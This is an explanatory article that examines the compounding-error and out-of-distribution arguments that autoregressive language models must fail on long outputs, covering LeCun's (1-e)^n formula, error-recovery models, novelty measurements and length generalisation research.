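# Are autoregressive language models doomed to fail on long sequences? The compounding-error and out-of-distribution arguments

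## How language models produce text, and the claim that they must fail at length

An autoregressive language model produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. The best-known chatbots use such models. Since 2023, several researchers and commentators have argued that text produced this way must go wrong if it is long enough, because each new piece has some chance of being wrong and later pieces build on the wrong ones. The most prominent of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023.

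The question matters mainly for long tasks, such as writing a lengthy mathematical proof or working through a software project by issuing thousands of commands, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. If the argument is right, bigger models and more data only postpone the failure, and reliable work on such tasks requires a different kind of system.

### One token at a time

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The sentence "White took the queen", from a commentary on a chess game, has four tokens if each word is one token and we ignore the full stop. The model is a very large mathematical function. It takes the sequence of tokens so far, up to a maximum length called the context window, and outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a 2023 post on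 the discussion forum LessWrong, stresses that the function stays the same at every step and that no separate memory of "the queen" survives from one step to the next. Anything the model computes about the position on the board comes from the text in the window.

Developers build such a function through next-token training, in which they adjust the model until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. If a human author wrote "White took the queen", the correct token after "White took the" is "queen". At the following position, the context is again the author's text, even if the model would have guessed a different word, so this procedure never makes the model continue from its own mistake.

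In use, a language model continues from its own output rather than from a human author's text. In a 2024 interview, quoted at length in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun explained that the system computes its probabilities, picks a token at random in proportion to them, shifts that token into the input and starts again. This random choice is called sampling. Suppose that after "White took the", the model gives 0.5 to "queen", 0.3 to "pawn" and 0.2 to "rook". It will write "queen" half the time, and every later step will then have "White took the queen" in its input, even if the queen is still on the board.

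Two settings affect which token is picked. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5, "queen" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and "rook" falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. Truncation removes the least likely candidates; if only the top two are kept, "queen" gets 0.625 and "pawn" 0.375. Lowering the temperature and truncating both make unlikely tokens rarer, and the distribution of the generated text therefore depends on these settings as well as on the trained function.

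The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

p(x1, …, xn) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × … × p(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

If "White" has probability 0.1 as the first word, "took" 0.1 after it, "the" 0.6 after that and "queen" 0.5 after that, then "White took the queen" has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.003. Multiplying probabilities this way is exact for any distribution over sequences, so writing from left to right does not by itself restrict which texts a model can produce, or how often. The multiplication also gives every long text a tiny probability, including those written by people, so it only makes sense to compare probabilities between texts of similar length.

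### Measuring the gap between model and source

The second version of the argument relies on some information theory. Let p be the source distribution, the probability distribution we imagine human text is drawn from, and let q be the model distribution, the probability distribution of the text the model generates.

Log loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of human text:

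L = −(1/n) × Σ log q(xt | x1, …, xt−1)

With the numbers above, the model's average loss on the chess sentence is about 1.45 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Next-token training consists of reducing this loss. Here q means the model's probabilities before any temperature change or truncation.

Entropy measures how uncertain the source itself is. For long text the useful figure is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per token that would remain even for a reader who knew p perfectly:

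H(p) = −(1/n) × average of log p(x1, …, xn) over human text, as n grows

If human commentators follow "White took the" with "queen" half the time and "pawn" half the time, the uncertainty about the next word is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. No model can average a lower loss at that step.

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average log-ratio between them on samples from the first:

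D(q||p) = average of log [q(x) / p(x)] over text x that the model generates

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree, and D(p||q) can differ from D(q||p). In the example of commentators who split evenly between "queen" and "pawn", a model might give 0.495 to each and the remaining 0.01 to "moon", which no human ever writes there. This model looks nearly perfect on human text, because D(p||q), which averages over human samples, is about 0.01 nats. But D(q||p), which averages over the model's samples, is infinite, because one time in a hundred the model writes a word that humans never would. Average log loss per token equals H(p) plus D(p||q), so training directly targets D(p||q), while claims about where generated text ends up concern D(q||p).

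### Which models the claim is about

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Developers train it further to answer requests, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe the usual methods: experts write example answers, or people rate the model's outputs and training makes the good ones more likely. When the output is a program or a proof, a computer can run or check it, so no human rater is needed. Developers create reasoning models by extending this kind of feedback. These models write out long working before they answer, in which they can try a step, check it and drop it.

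A base model has learned only from text that others wrote, while models whose outputs were rated or checked during training have learned partly from their own output. A breakdown in a base model is therefore weak evidence about a reasoning model, and a reasoning model's success does not show that next-token training alone is enough. The claim's scope is also a little unclear. In the 2026 conversation, LeCun describes systems that generate many candidate sequences and select the best as "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models).

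### LeCun's statements, 2022 to 2026

The phrase "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" dates from March 2023, when LeCun put it on a slide and explained his reasoning on Twitter. If each token has probability e of leaving the tree of correct answers, he wrote, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1-e)^n. He argued that training could make e smaller but could not eliminate the problem, and that a real solution would have to give up autoregression while keeping the fluency. On 24 March he took the "yes" side in a public debate that the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness had announced as *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* On 27 March the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2023) disputed the idea of a "monotonic worsening of error" on Twitter.

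Some later writers put the origin a year earlier. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, as the most-cited statement of the argument. This looks mistaken, because Miranda quotes no passage from the paper and LeCun does not seem to treat it as the source. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture on 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) cites only a 2023 paper by Dziri, Choi and colleagues beside the formula. He cites the position paper many slides later, for the architecture he wants to build instead. That fits his interview with ZDNET, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, where he compared the paper to a statement of the basic principles for building rockets.

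LeCun makes the claim most bluntly on the Harvard slide. He writes that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", that they are not controllable, and that the probability of a correct answer is (1-e)^n. Beside this he draws a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of "correct" answers inside it. The last line reads "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)". The formula requires errors to be independent, but he doesn't mention this assumption on the slide.

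In the Fridman interview of the same year, he was more careful. He said the exponential decline follows if errors are independent across tokens, and he called this "a very strong assumption". He also described a partial remedy. People's questions resemble one another, so developers can collect good answers to perhaps 80% of them and fine-tune the model on those, but this leaves an enormous set of prompts uncovered.

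By 2025, LeCun's slide included the caveat. At a New York University seminar on 10 September, the line with the formula contained the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. The slide still described the problem as exponential and not fixable without a redesign. Much of what LeCun said in public that year was not about length. In a May interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, his main complaint was that predicting discrete tokens works for language but fails for a continuous physical world, The Decoder reported. In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to pursue his alternative at a new company.

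LeCun continues in this direction in his 2026 conversation with Manyika, where he lists three limitations of language models. First, no system can predict every detail of the physical world. Second, a pure language model cannot plan by searching among possible actions, because it lacks a world model, a component that predicts the result of an imagined action. Third, training on expert answers never covers the long tail of unusual questions. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports the point about search from another conversation with LeCun. The list does not include the growth of error with length. LeCun's 2024 lecture already contained the complaints about planning and world models that he now leads with, so the omission should not be read as a retraction.

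### The 2023 exchange on LessWrong

The out-of-distribution version of the argument developed among LeCun's readers. Razied, a LessWrong commenter, set out to explain LeCun's argument, agreed with it, and changed it. Razied wrote that being superhuman at predicting the next token of human text does not imply being able to generate arbitrarily long text from the same distribution. In Razied's example, ChatGPT is writing chess commentary and at some point writes that a player has captured the queen when no one has. Chess books do not make this mistake, so the context no longer resembles the training data, and the model continues as if the statement were true.

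Unlike LeCun, Razied blamed learning by pure imitation rather than autoregression. Razied thought that a model could stay coherent for a long time while writing one token at a time, if its training data contained enough of its own mistakes followed by corrections. But Razied doubted that anyone would ever assemble such a dataset, which would have to be many times bigger than the internet.

*Contra LeCun* reproduced this summary and responded to it, and the argument continued in the comments. One commenter argued that LeCun was "trivially wrong" because inner monologue works, an example Gwern also gave on Twitter. In inner monologue, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. It can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can rise and then fall.

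Razied's reply separated two claims that had been conflated. The first is that the probability of factual errors always increases as the text gets longer, and Razied accepted that inner monologue refutes it. The second, which Razied considered much stronger, is that generated sequences very quickly become improbable as human text, compared with other sequences of the same length. The post's author then asked for an argument for the second claim that didn't rely on the first, and Razied derived one from entropy and KL divergence.

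The author accepted the derivation but disputed Razied's conclusion that improbable text must also be incoherent or false unless the model generalises very far. Within days, Razied wrote that "LLMs are doomed" was "a much stronger statement than I actually believe right now". By then Razied had repeated the chess test with GPT-4, which played legal and decent moves for much longer than its predecessor before it lost track of the position.

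According to the compounding-error argument, each token has some chance of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, so the chance that the whole output is correct falls exponentially towards zero as it gets longer. The out-of-distribution argument is that the probability of generated text under the distribution of human text falls exponentially with length, so a model must generalise further beyond its training data to remain coherent and true.

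## The compounding-error formula and its assumptions

Suppose a model is writing commentary on a chess game, and each token has a 1% chance of making the commentary wrong. The chance that 100 tokens pass without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 4 in 100,000. The compounding-error formula, (1-e)^n, is this calculation for any error rate e and any length n. It rests on four premises:

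1. There is a fixed tree of correct answers, so after each token the text is either still on one of its branches or off the tree.
2. Every token has the same probability e of taking the text off the tree.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one token does not change the chance of a mistake at another.
4. Text that has left the tree never returns to it.

If the tree of correct answers is fixed, we can check after each token whether the text is still on it. If the error rate is constant, each token keeps the text on the tree with probability 1-e. If errors are independent, we can multiply these probabilities, so the text stays on the tree for all n tokens with probability (1-e)^n. If text that leaves the tree can never return, only an answer that never left can be correct, so (1-e)^n is also the probability that the finished answer is correct.

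Miranda doubts that the formula describes real systems but accepts the algebra and restates it as a half-life. For a small error rate e, the chance of success halves every (ln 2)/e tokens, or about every 70 tokens at 1% and about every 700 at 0.1%.

None of these premises is specific to language models. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* noted that the same reasoning would apply to evolution and science, which have both lasted a very long time without collapsing. Natural selection and experiments remove errors along the way.

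### How accuracy translates into length

If we set (1-e)^n equal to a target success rate s and solve for n, we get the horizon length:

n = ln(s) / ln(1−e)

At an error rate of 1%, the horizon is 69 steps for a 50% chance of success, 22 steps for 80%, and a single step for 99%. A model would need an error rate of about one in 95,000 to have a 90% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error.

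Razied thought this was bad news for language models. In the comment that *Contra LeCun* reproduced, Razied wrote that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat", yet it "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from LeCun's premises but find it encouraging. When the accuracy of a single step, p, is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly (ln 2)/(1−p), and it grows with p at a rate of roughly (ln 2)/(1−p)². Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% lengthens the horizon from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while raising it from 98% to 99% lengthens it from 34 steps to 69.

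Raising step accuracy by one percentage point, from 98% to 99%, halves the error rate. Sinha and colleagues show that if the horizon starts at one step and keeps doubling, step accuracy after t doublings is 2^(−1/2^t). Going from 32 steps to 64 requires raising accuracy from 97.9% to 98.9%, and the next doubling requires only a further rise to 99.5%. Scores on a single-step benchmark would therefore improve more and more slowly while the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially.

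However, a small gain in percentage points may be hard to achieve, since each halving of the error rate might be harder than the last. The formula doesn't model that difficulty. It also sets no fixed limit on length, because a low enough error rate makes success likely at any given length, even though a long enough output will almost certainly contain an error if the rate stays the same. LeCun's "not fixable" therefore depends on the further claim that error rates cannot fall as fast as the tasks people want done get longer.

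### When the error rate changes along the way

There is an exact formula that requires neither independence nor a constant rate. By the chain rule,

P(no error in n steps) = (1−e1) × (1−e2) × … × (1−en)

where et is the conditional error rate, the chance of a first error at step t given that none has occurred before it. This holds however the errors depend on one another. The compounding-error formula is the special case in which et never changes, so what matters is whether et falls as the text grows, and how quickly.

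Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For small error rates, the logarithm of the success probability is roughly minus the total e1 + e2 + … + en. If this total grows without limit, the success probability goes to zero. If it stays finite, and no single step is certain to fail, the success probability levels off above zero. The table gives the probability of no error under four patterns of error rates.

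| Conditional error rate at step t | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10^−44 |
| 1/(2t) | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 1/(t+1)² | 0.505 | 0.5005 | 0.50005 |
| t/10,000 | 0.60 | 3 × 10^−23 | 0 |

In the second row, the error rate starts at 50%, reaches 1% at step 50 and keeps falling. The probability of a flawless output after n steps is about 1/√(πn), so an output 100 times longer is only ten times less likely to be flawless. This probability is lower than with a constant 1% error rate at 100 steps, but far higher at 10,000. It still approaches zero as the output grows, even though the error rate does too.

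If the error rate at step t is 1/(t+1)², it starts at 25% and falls fast enough to keep the success probability from approaching zero. When we multiply the success probabilities of the first n steps, most of the factors cancel, leaving exactly (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which tends to one half as n grows. Such a model makes most of its errors early, and if it gets through the first hundred steps without an error, it will probably never make one.

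In the last row, the error rate rises from 0.01% at the first step to 1% at step 100 and 10% at step 1,000. At 100 steps this model beats the one with a constant 1% rate, but after that its chance of success falls faster than exponentially. Dropping the assumption of a constant rate can therefore lower a language model's predicted success as well as raise it. Sinha and colleagues measured a rising error rate in models that answered without written working.

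The formula's conclusion depends more on et staying above some floor than on independence, the caveat that LeCun later added to his slide. If et never drops below, say, 0.1%, the probability of success falls at least as fast as 0.999^n, whether or not the errors are independent. Dependence between errors helps only by lowering et. For example, suppose one token in a hundred is wrong, but wrong tokens come in runs of ten because a false sentence about the queen counts as ten wrong tokens. A new run then starts roughly once in a thousand tokens, and the 50% horizon is about 690 tokens instead of 69.

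Differences between prompts can also flatten the success curve. Suppose a model never errs on half of all prompts and errs on 2% of tokens on the other half. Its average error rate at the first token is 1%, but after 1,000 tokens about half of its answers are still flawless, because nearly all the errors fall on the hard prompts. A flattening curve therefore does not prove that the risk of error per token falls as an individual answer gets longer.

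### Errors that the model can repair

The premise that text never returns to the tree is the easiest one to doubt. Miranda suggests replacing it with a chain of two states, on track and off track. On each step, a model that is on track goes off with probability e, and a model that is off track recovers with probability r. If it starts on track, then

P(on track after n steps) = r/(e+r) + [e/(e+r)] × (1−e−r)^n

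With r = 0, this reduces to (1-e)^n. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, the probability of being on track after n steps is 0.952 + 0.048 × 0.79^n. The second term is close to zero after twenty steps, so the model has about a 95% chance of being on track whether it is at step 20 or step 20,000. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is still about 4 in 100,000. A typical run of that length contains nine or ten errors, and each lasts five steps on average.

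The chain treats every error as equally easy to repair, which is too optimistic. Suppose one error in a hundred is beyond repair. Such errors occur about once every 10,500 steps, and half of all runs hit one by around step 7,300. The decay is exponential again, but about a hundred times slower. Miranda therefore defines e in the formula as the probability of an unrecoverable error. We can't measure that probability by counting the visible mistakes in a model's output, because most of them may be repairable.

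"The tree of correct answers" can mean two things. It could contain only texts in which every statement is true. A model will leave this tree fairly often and can never return, because the false statement stays in the text, but it may still reach a correct answer. Alternatively, the tree could contain every text that can still end in a correct answer. Leaving this tree rules out a correct answer by definition, but a model will rarely leave it, because almost any wrong start can be followed by "that was a mistake" and a correction. LeCun's conclusion requires errors that happen as often as departures from the first tree and rule out a correct answer, as departures from the second do.

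Which tree applies depends on the task. Some tasks do demand flawlessness:

- copying out a long serial number
- commentating live on a game, where listeners hear each sentence as it comes
- making payments or deleting files, where a wrong step takes effect immediately

For these tasks, the chance of success is the product of (1−et), even if the model later acknowledges an error. Sinha and colleagues also score their benchmark this way, counting a task as done only if the model made no mistakes along the way.

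Many other tasks need only a correct final result. If a maths problem is marked only on its final answer, abandoned attempts don't count against it. A program has to pass its tests after the last edit, however many earlier versions failed. Formal proofs fall in between, because the finished proof must be free of errors but the search for it can include many if a checker rejects the bad steps. Long practical tasks often combine hundreds of reversible steps with a few irreversible ones.

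### Gwern and Razied on whether error only accumulates

The commenter who called LeCun "trivially wrong" relied on this kind of repair, which can happen in inner monologue. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) identifies the commenter as Gwern. Gwern took LeCun's core claim to be that the probability of error can only go up, so a single counterexample was enough to refute it. Gwern also addressed the possible defence that the total log loss of a text can only grow with each added token. This is true, but the final answer can still become more likely to be right.

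Razied conceded the point for factual errors, though not for the separate claim about improbable text. I think the concession is correct, but the example proves less than Gwern's "Nothing more need be said" suggests. The chance that a text is flawless can only fall as it gets longer, but the chance that the model's current answer is right can rise again. One successful correction shows only that the recovery rate is above zero. Whether a model stays accurate over thousands of steps depends on how that rate compares with the error rate, and on how many errors can't be corrected.

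Models sometimes correct themselves without being asked. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model then wrote that this was not true and that he ran Facebook. On other attempts it carried on with the false premise, which is reasonable if the text might be fiction. This is an anecdote about one sentence, so it doesn't establish the recovery rate.

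In Razied's chess game against GPT-4, the model failed to catch its own error. The prompt told it to write a paragraph after each move working out whether the move was legal, and to pick another if it was not. On its 25th move, GPT-4 decided to capture with a rook, although it had no rooks left, and its paragraph concluded that the move was legal. The model had lost track of the board, which caused both the bad move and the faulty check. Razied's prompt gave only the list of moves, so the model had to work out the position for itself. Gwern had suggested a fairer test, in which the model has the full position at every move.

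Recovery rates probably also differ between skills. One commenter in the same thread expected grammar to hold up at any length, because the internet is full of small grammatical mistakes followed by correct text, and a model can learn from these how to recover. The commenter expected more trouble with scientific papers, because scientists correct their mistakes before they publish.

### Whether only a few tokens matter

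The formula also treats all tokens alike, which is unrealistic. In "White took the queen", the word "the" can hardly go wrong, while "queen" depends on the position. Arbuzov and colleagues base an alternative model on this difference. They call a token "key" if getting it right depends on distant context or on general knowledge. Key tokens have a high error rate and all other tokens have a low one:

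P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens among the n. Under the paper's assumption that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, the result depends mostly on how fast k grows. For example, suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, the error rate on key tokens is 10%, and there are no errors elsewhere. If k grows like the natural logarithm of n, there are about 9 key tokens and the chance that the whole text is correct is 38%. If k grows like the square root of n, there are 100 key tokens and the chance is about 3 in 100,000. If k stops growing at 20, the chance is 12% and doesn't fall further for longer texts.

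The evidence they give does not show that k grows slowly. They rely mainly on a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. But if the share is fixed at 9%, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is exponential again. With a 10% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token text has about an 8 in 100,000 chance of being correct. A uniform error rate of 1% gives about 4 in 100,000, so concentrating the errors in a few tokens barely helps.

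They also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with less than 1.5% loss of accuracy, and argue that this requires k to be bounded. But a 99% reduction is also a proportion. It measures how much of an existing text the model has to keep, not how many chances the model has to make an error while writing.

The slow growth of k is therefore a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that even a book-length argument works within a finite frame of knowledge and needs only a bounded number of critical decisions. This might be true of an essay that develops one thesis, but it seems much less likely for a software project, where every new component requires new decisions. It is also not enough for the error rate on the other tokens to approach zero. If that rate is 1/(2t), for example, the probability of success still falls to zero.

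Contrary to another of their arguments, the independent-error model can explain gains from majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Majority voting raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. If each attempt is right 37% of the time and the wrong attempts scatter over dozens of different answers, the right answer will usually be the most common one.

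The paper calls its framework "a synthesis, not a derivation". It reports that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the slower decay curves are not fitted to data. The framework is useful mainly because it identifies a quantity worth measuring, the number of consequential decisions in a text as a function of its length.

### A proof that assumes errors are permanent

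Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an exponential law without assuming independence or a constant error rate. The paper counts a model's output as acceptable if some measure of its distance from a reference answer is within a tolerance. For prose, the measure can ignore differences in wording that don't change the meaning.

The proof depends on two assumptions. One is that adding more tokens never brings two texts closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. The other is a floor under the error rate. As long as the output is within the tolerance, the next token always has a probability of at least ε of breaking the whole tolerance by itself. Under these assumptions,

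P(acceptable after n tokens) ≤ γ × e^(−εn)

where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that accounts for smaller deviations using up part of the tolerance. With ε at 1%, a text of 1,000 tokens is acceptable less than 5 times in 100,000. This is the product of (1−et) again, with every et at or above ε.

The theorem makes LeCun's argument rigorous for systems that never repair their errors and whose error rate stays above a fixed floor. Majumdar assumes that language models are such systems, which is the point in dispute. The assumption of permanent error fails whenever the standard allows revision. If only the final answer counts, adding "no, the answer is 12" can bring a wrong text closer to a correct one. For computer code, Majumdar suggests measuring distance by the number of failed tests, but in languages such as Python a later definition of a function can replace a faulty one, so that number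 can fall as the program grows. The floor is also a strong assumption when the tolerance is generous, because a single token will then rarely ruin the whole text. The paper's two numerical illustrations concern benchmark scores and correlations between tokens, and neither tests the decay.

Majumdar does consider outside repair, in which a perfect checker periodically inspects the text and replaces any faulty part. The paper proves that this can only raise γ, which slows the decay. Majumdar expects such checkers to work well for code, where errors tend to show up close to their source, and badly for poetry, where the right word may depend on lines not yet written. But the factor e^(−εn) remains, because the bound only covers runs that stay within the tolerance throughout, so a run that exceeds it and is then repaired still counts as a failure. In the two-state chain, such a run counts as back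 on track, and regular checks can keep the success rate level at any length.

Miranda proposes to pair a model with an automatic checker, such as the one for the proof language Lean, measure how often the model succeeds at different lengths, and see whether (1-e)^n or the two-state chain fits the results better. Miranda's post reports no data from such a test.

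## Four meanings of "out of distribution"

In the thread that *Contra LeCun* reproduced, Razied called generated text out of distribution both because the model wrote part of it and because it has a low probability as human text. Other researchers use the phrase for text that is absent from the training data, or for inputs of unusual length. Text often has one of these properties without the others, and some do more harm than others.

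Take a context of n tokens, x1, …, xn:

- It is *new* if this exact sequence appears nowhere in the training data.
- It is *self-written* if the model, and not a human, produced at least some of its tokens.
- It is *over-length* if n is greater than T, the length of the longest sequence the model processed in training.
- It is *improbable* if −(1/n) × log p(x1, …, xn) exceeds the entropy rate H(p) by more than a chosen margin. A typical sequence stays within the margin.

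A language model computes its probabilities from the tokens alone, without access to who wrote them. If it writes a paragraph identical to a human author's, it therefore assigns the same probabilities to what comes next in both cases. Exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human-written context and generating from self-written context, can thus do harm only if the model's text differs in content from human text. Reasoning models also train partly on their own output, so self-written text is familiar to them.

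### Five cases

The table applies the four definitions to five contexts. The proof and the chess commentary are a few hundred tokens long, the words on the shuffled page are in random order, and the long prompt is ordinary human prose.

| Context | New | Self-written | Over-length | Improbable | Is sense at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new human novel | Yes | No | Only if longer than T | No | Not unless it is over-length |
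| A correct proof written by a model | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, in style | No |
| A model's chess commentary that wrongly says the queen was captured | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at the false sentence | Yes |
| A shuffled page | Yes | No | No | Extremely | Already lost |
| A prompt longer than any training example | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends on the model |

The model wrote both the proof and the commentary, and both are new, but only the commentary is likely to cause it to make mistakes. The same commentary would be just as likely to do so if a careless human had written it.

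Improbability fits the cases better, but it is only a rough guide to errors. Suppose a false capture like this one occurs once in a million comparable sentences in chess books. It then lowers the commentary's log-probability by about 14 nats. Over 500 tokens that is less than 0.03 nats per token, which is probably too small to notice amid the ordinary variation between human texts. A correct proof in a wordy style that mathematicians avoid might lower the log-probability by 0.1 nats at every token, or 50 nats over the same length. By this measure, the correct proof is further from human text than the commentary with the false capture.

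The shuffled page is improbable at nearly every word, and there is some evidence that models give such text too much probability. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used one GPT-2 model as an artificial language, so they knew the true probability of every sentence. They trained other models on a million sentences from it and compared those models' probabilities with the true ones. The trained models gave genuine sentences too little probability. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because D(p||q) cannot be negative. But it was larger for rarer sentences, and the models gave too much probability to sentences the researchers had garbled. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

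### Why almost every context is new

LeBrun and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a park pond filled to the brim with Diet Coke. Probably nobody had written it before, but any English speaker understands it. We can use the entropy rate H to estimate how quickly text becomes new in this sense. A typical continuation of n tokens has probability about e^(−nH), and the typical continuations together have nearly all the probability, so there are about e^(nH) of them.

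The usual estimate of H comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's log loss from its size and its training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. They interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the loss that would remain for an ideal model. The other two terms are excess loss, one due to the model's limited size and the other to its limited training. If E really is H(p), the excess loss is D(p||q) per token.

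Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and repeated the fit. Their numbers differed, partly because the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, as that team confirmed. The table shows both formulas applied to Chinchilla, the largest model from the 2022 paper, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

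| Nats per token, except the last row | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy estimate, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Excess loss from limited size | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Excess loss from limited training | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total excess loss | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Typical continuations of 50 tokens | 6 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^39 |

Chinchilla's training data contain at most 1.4 × 10^12 different runs of 50 tokens. On the lower estimate of entropy, the number of typical 50-token continuations is more than 10^24 times larger, so the next 50 tokens of a human text almost certainly don't appear in the training data. Typical continuations begin to outnumber the runs in the training data at a length of about 17 tokens.

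The entropy estimate is less certain than its decimals suggest, because E is the loss of an infinitely large model with unlimited data, which nobody can observe directly. For each of four published datasets, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* formulas that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, but whose estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that predictions from this kind of formula get worse with a wider gap between the small models used for the fit and the large model being predicted. The excess loss of 0.16 to 0.23 nats is therefore a rough figure. The conclusion about newness is much safer, because even if the true entropy were half the lower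 estimate, the crossover would move from 17 tokens to 33, and 50 tokens would still have about 2 × 10^18 typical continuations.

Direct counts support this. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a training set of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for every n-gram (run of n tokens) in text generated by Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile. They compared the results with those for Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date.

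| Share of n-grams absent from the training data | Pythia-12B | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

For sequences longer than a few tokens, then, the model's text is slightly less new than human text. Many of the long matches were software licences and boilerplate code, including a 64-token passage that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Larger models copied more than smaller ones, and models also copied more when sampling was less random. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of 10-grams were new, although 98% of 100-grams still were.

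An earlier study by McCoy and colleagues, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), also found that most runs of five or more words were new, but its models' text was more novel than human text for runs longer than six words. The 2021 study used much smaller models and training sets, which Merrill and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

Merrill and colleagues also found that, for every n, the share of new n-grams stayed roughly constant throughout 1,000-token texts. The context as a whole becomes new within a few dozen tokens and stays new. If newness alone made models fail, they would fail by the second or third sentence, on human prompts as well as on their own output.

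Exact matching can count a paraphrase of a training document as new even though only its wording is new. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares passages by meaning, using numerical representations of text. It tests two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, against their complete training data. A score of 1 means that a passage is as similar to the training data as fresh human text is. The paper found reuse over much longer passages than exact matching reveals. But when SmolLM continued a 1,000-token human text, it scored about 1, so its continuations were about as new in meaning as human writing. Without a prompt, the models stayed closer to their training data, and longer passages were mostly newer than short ones. The measure also counts nonsense as new, as the paper acknowledges, so for open-ended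 text it cannot distinguish invention from nonsense.

### Contexts longer than any in training

Over-length contexts are a more serious problem, because a model can handle every length up to T and then fail. Length generalisation is the ability to keep performing well at lengths beyond T. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) defines it using perplexity, the exponential of the log loss. A model generalises to a longer length if its average perplexity at the later positions is no higher than a reference level from earlier in the sequence.

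That paper studies recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state that they update at each token. Its "unexplored states hypothesis" is that these models fail because long inputs drive the state to values it never took in training. Two such models, Mamba-2 and GLA, generalised better when trained on longer contexts.

Most language models are transformers, which look back at the tokens in the window instead of keeping such a state. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), transformers trained from scratch on algorithmic tasks have generalised to longer inputs on some tasks but apparently not on most. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes one theoretical account of the difference. Under an idealised procedure for inferring a rule from examples, transformers are guaranteed to generalise on exactly the problems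 that can be solved in C-RASP, a small programming language that matches what a certain class of transformers can compute.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a result with a more intuitive condition: a transformer generalises if its internal behaviour on long sequences can be "simulated" by its behaviour on the shorter training sequences. For example, a model that finds the latest mention of the queen by looking for the word "queen" can do the same in a longer commentary, but a model that has learned to look at particular positions, counted from the start, cannot. They also derive bounds on how long the training sequences must be, which are higher for harder tasks.

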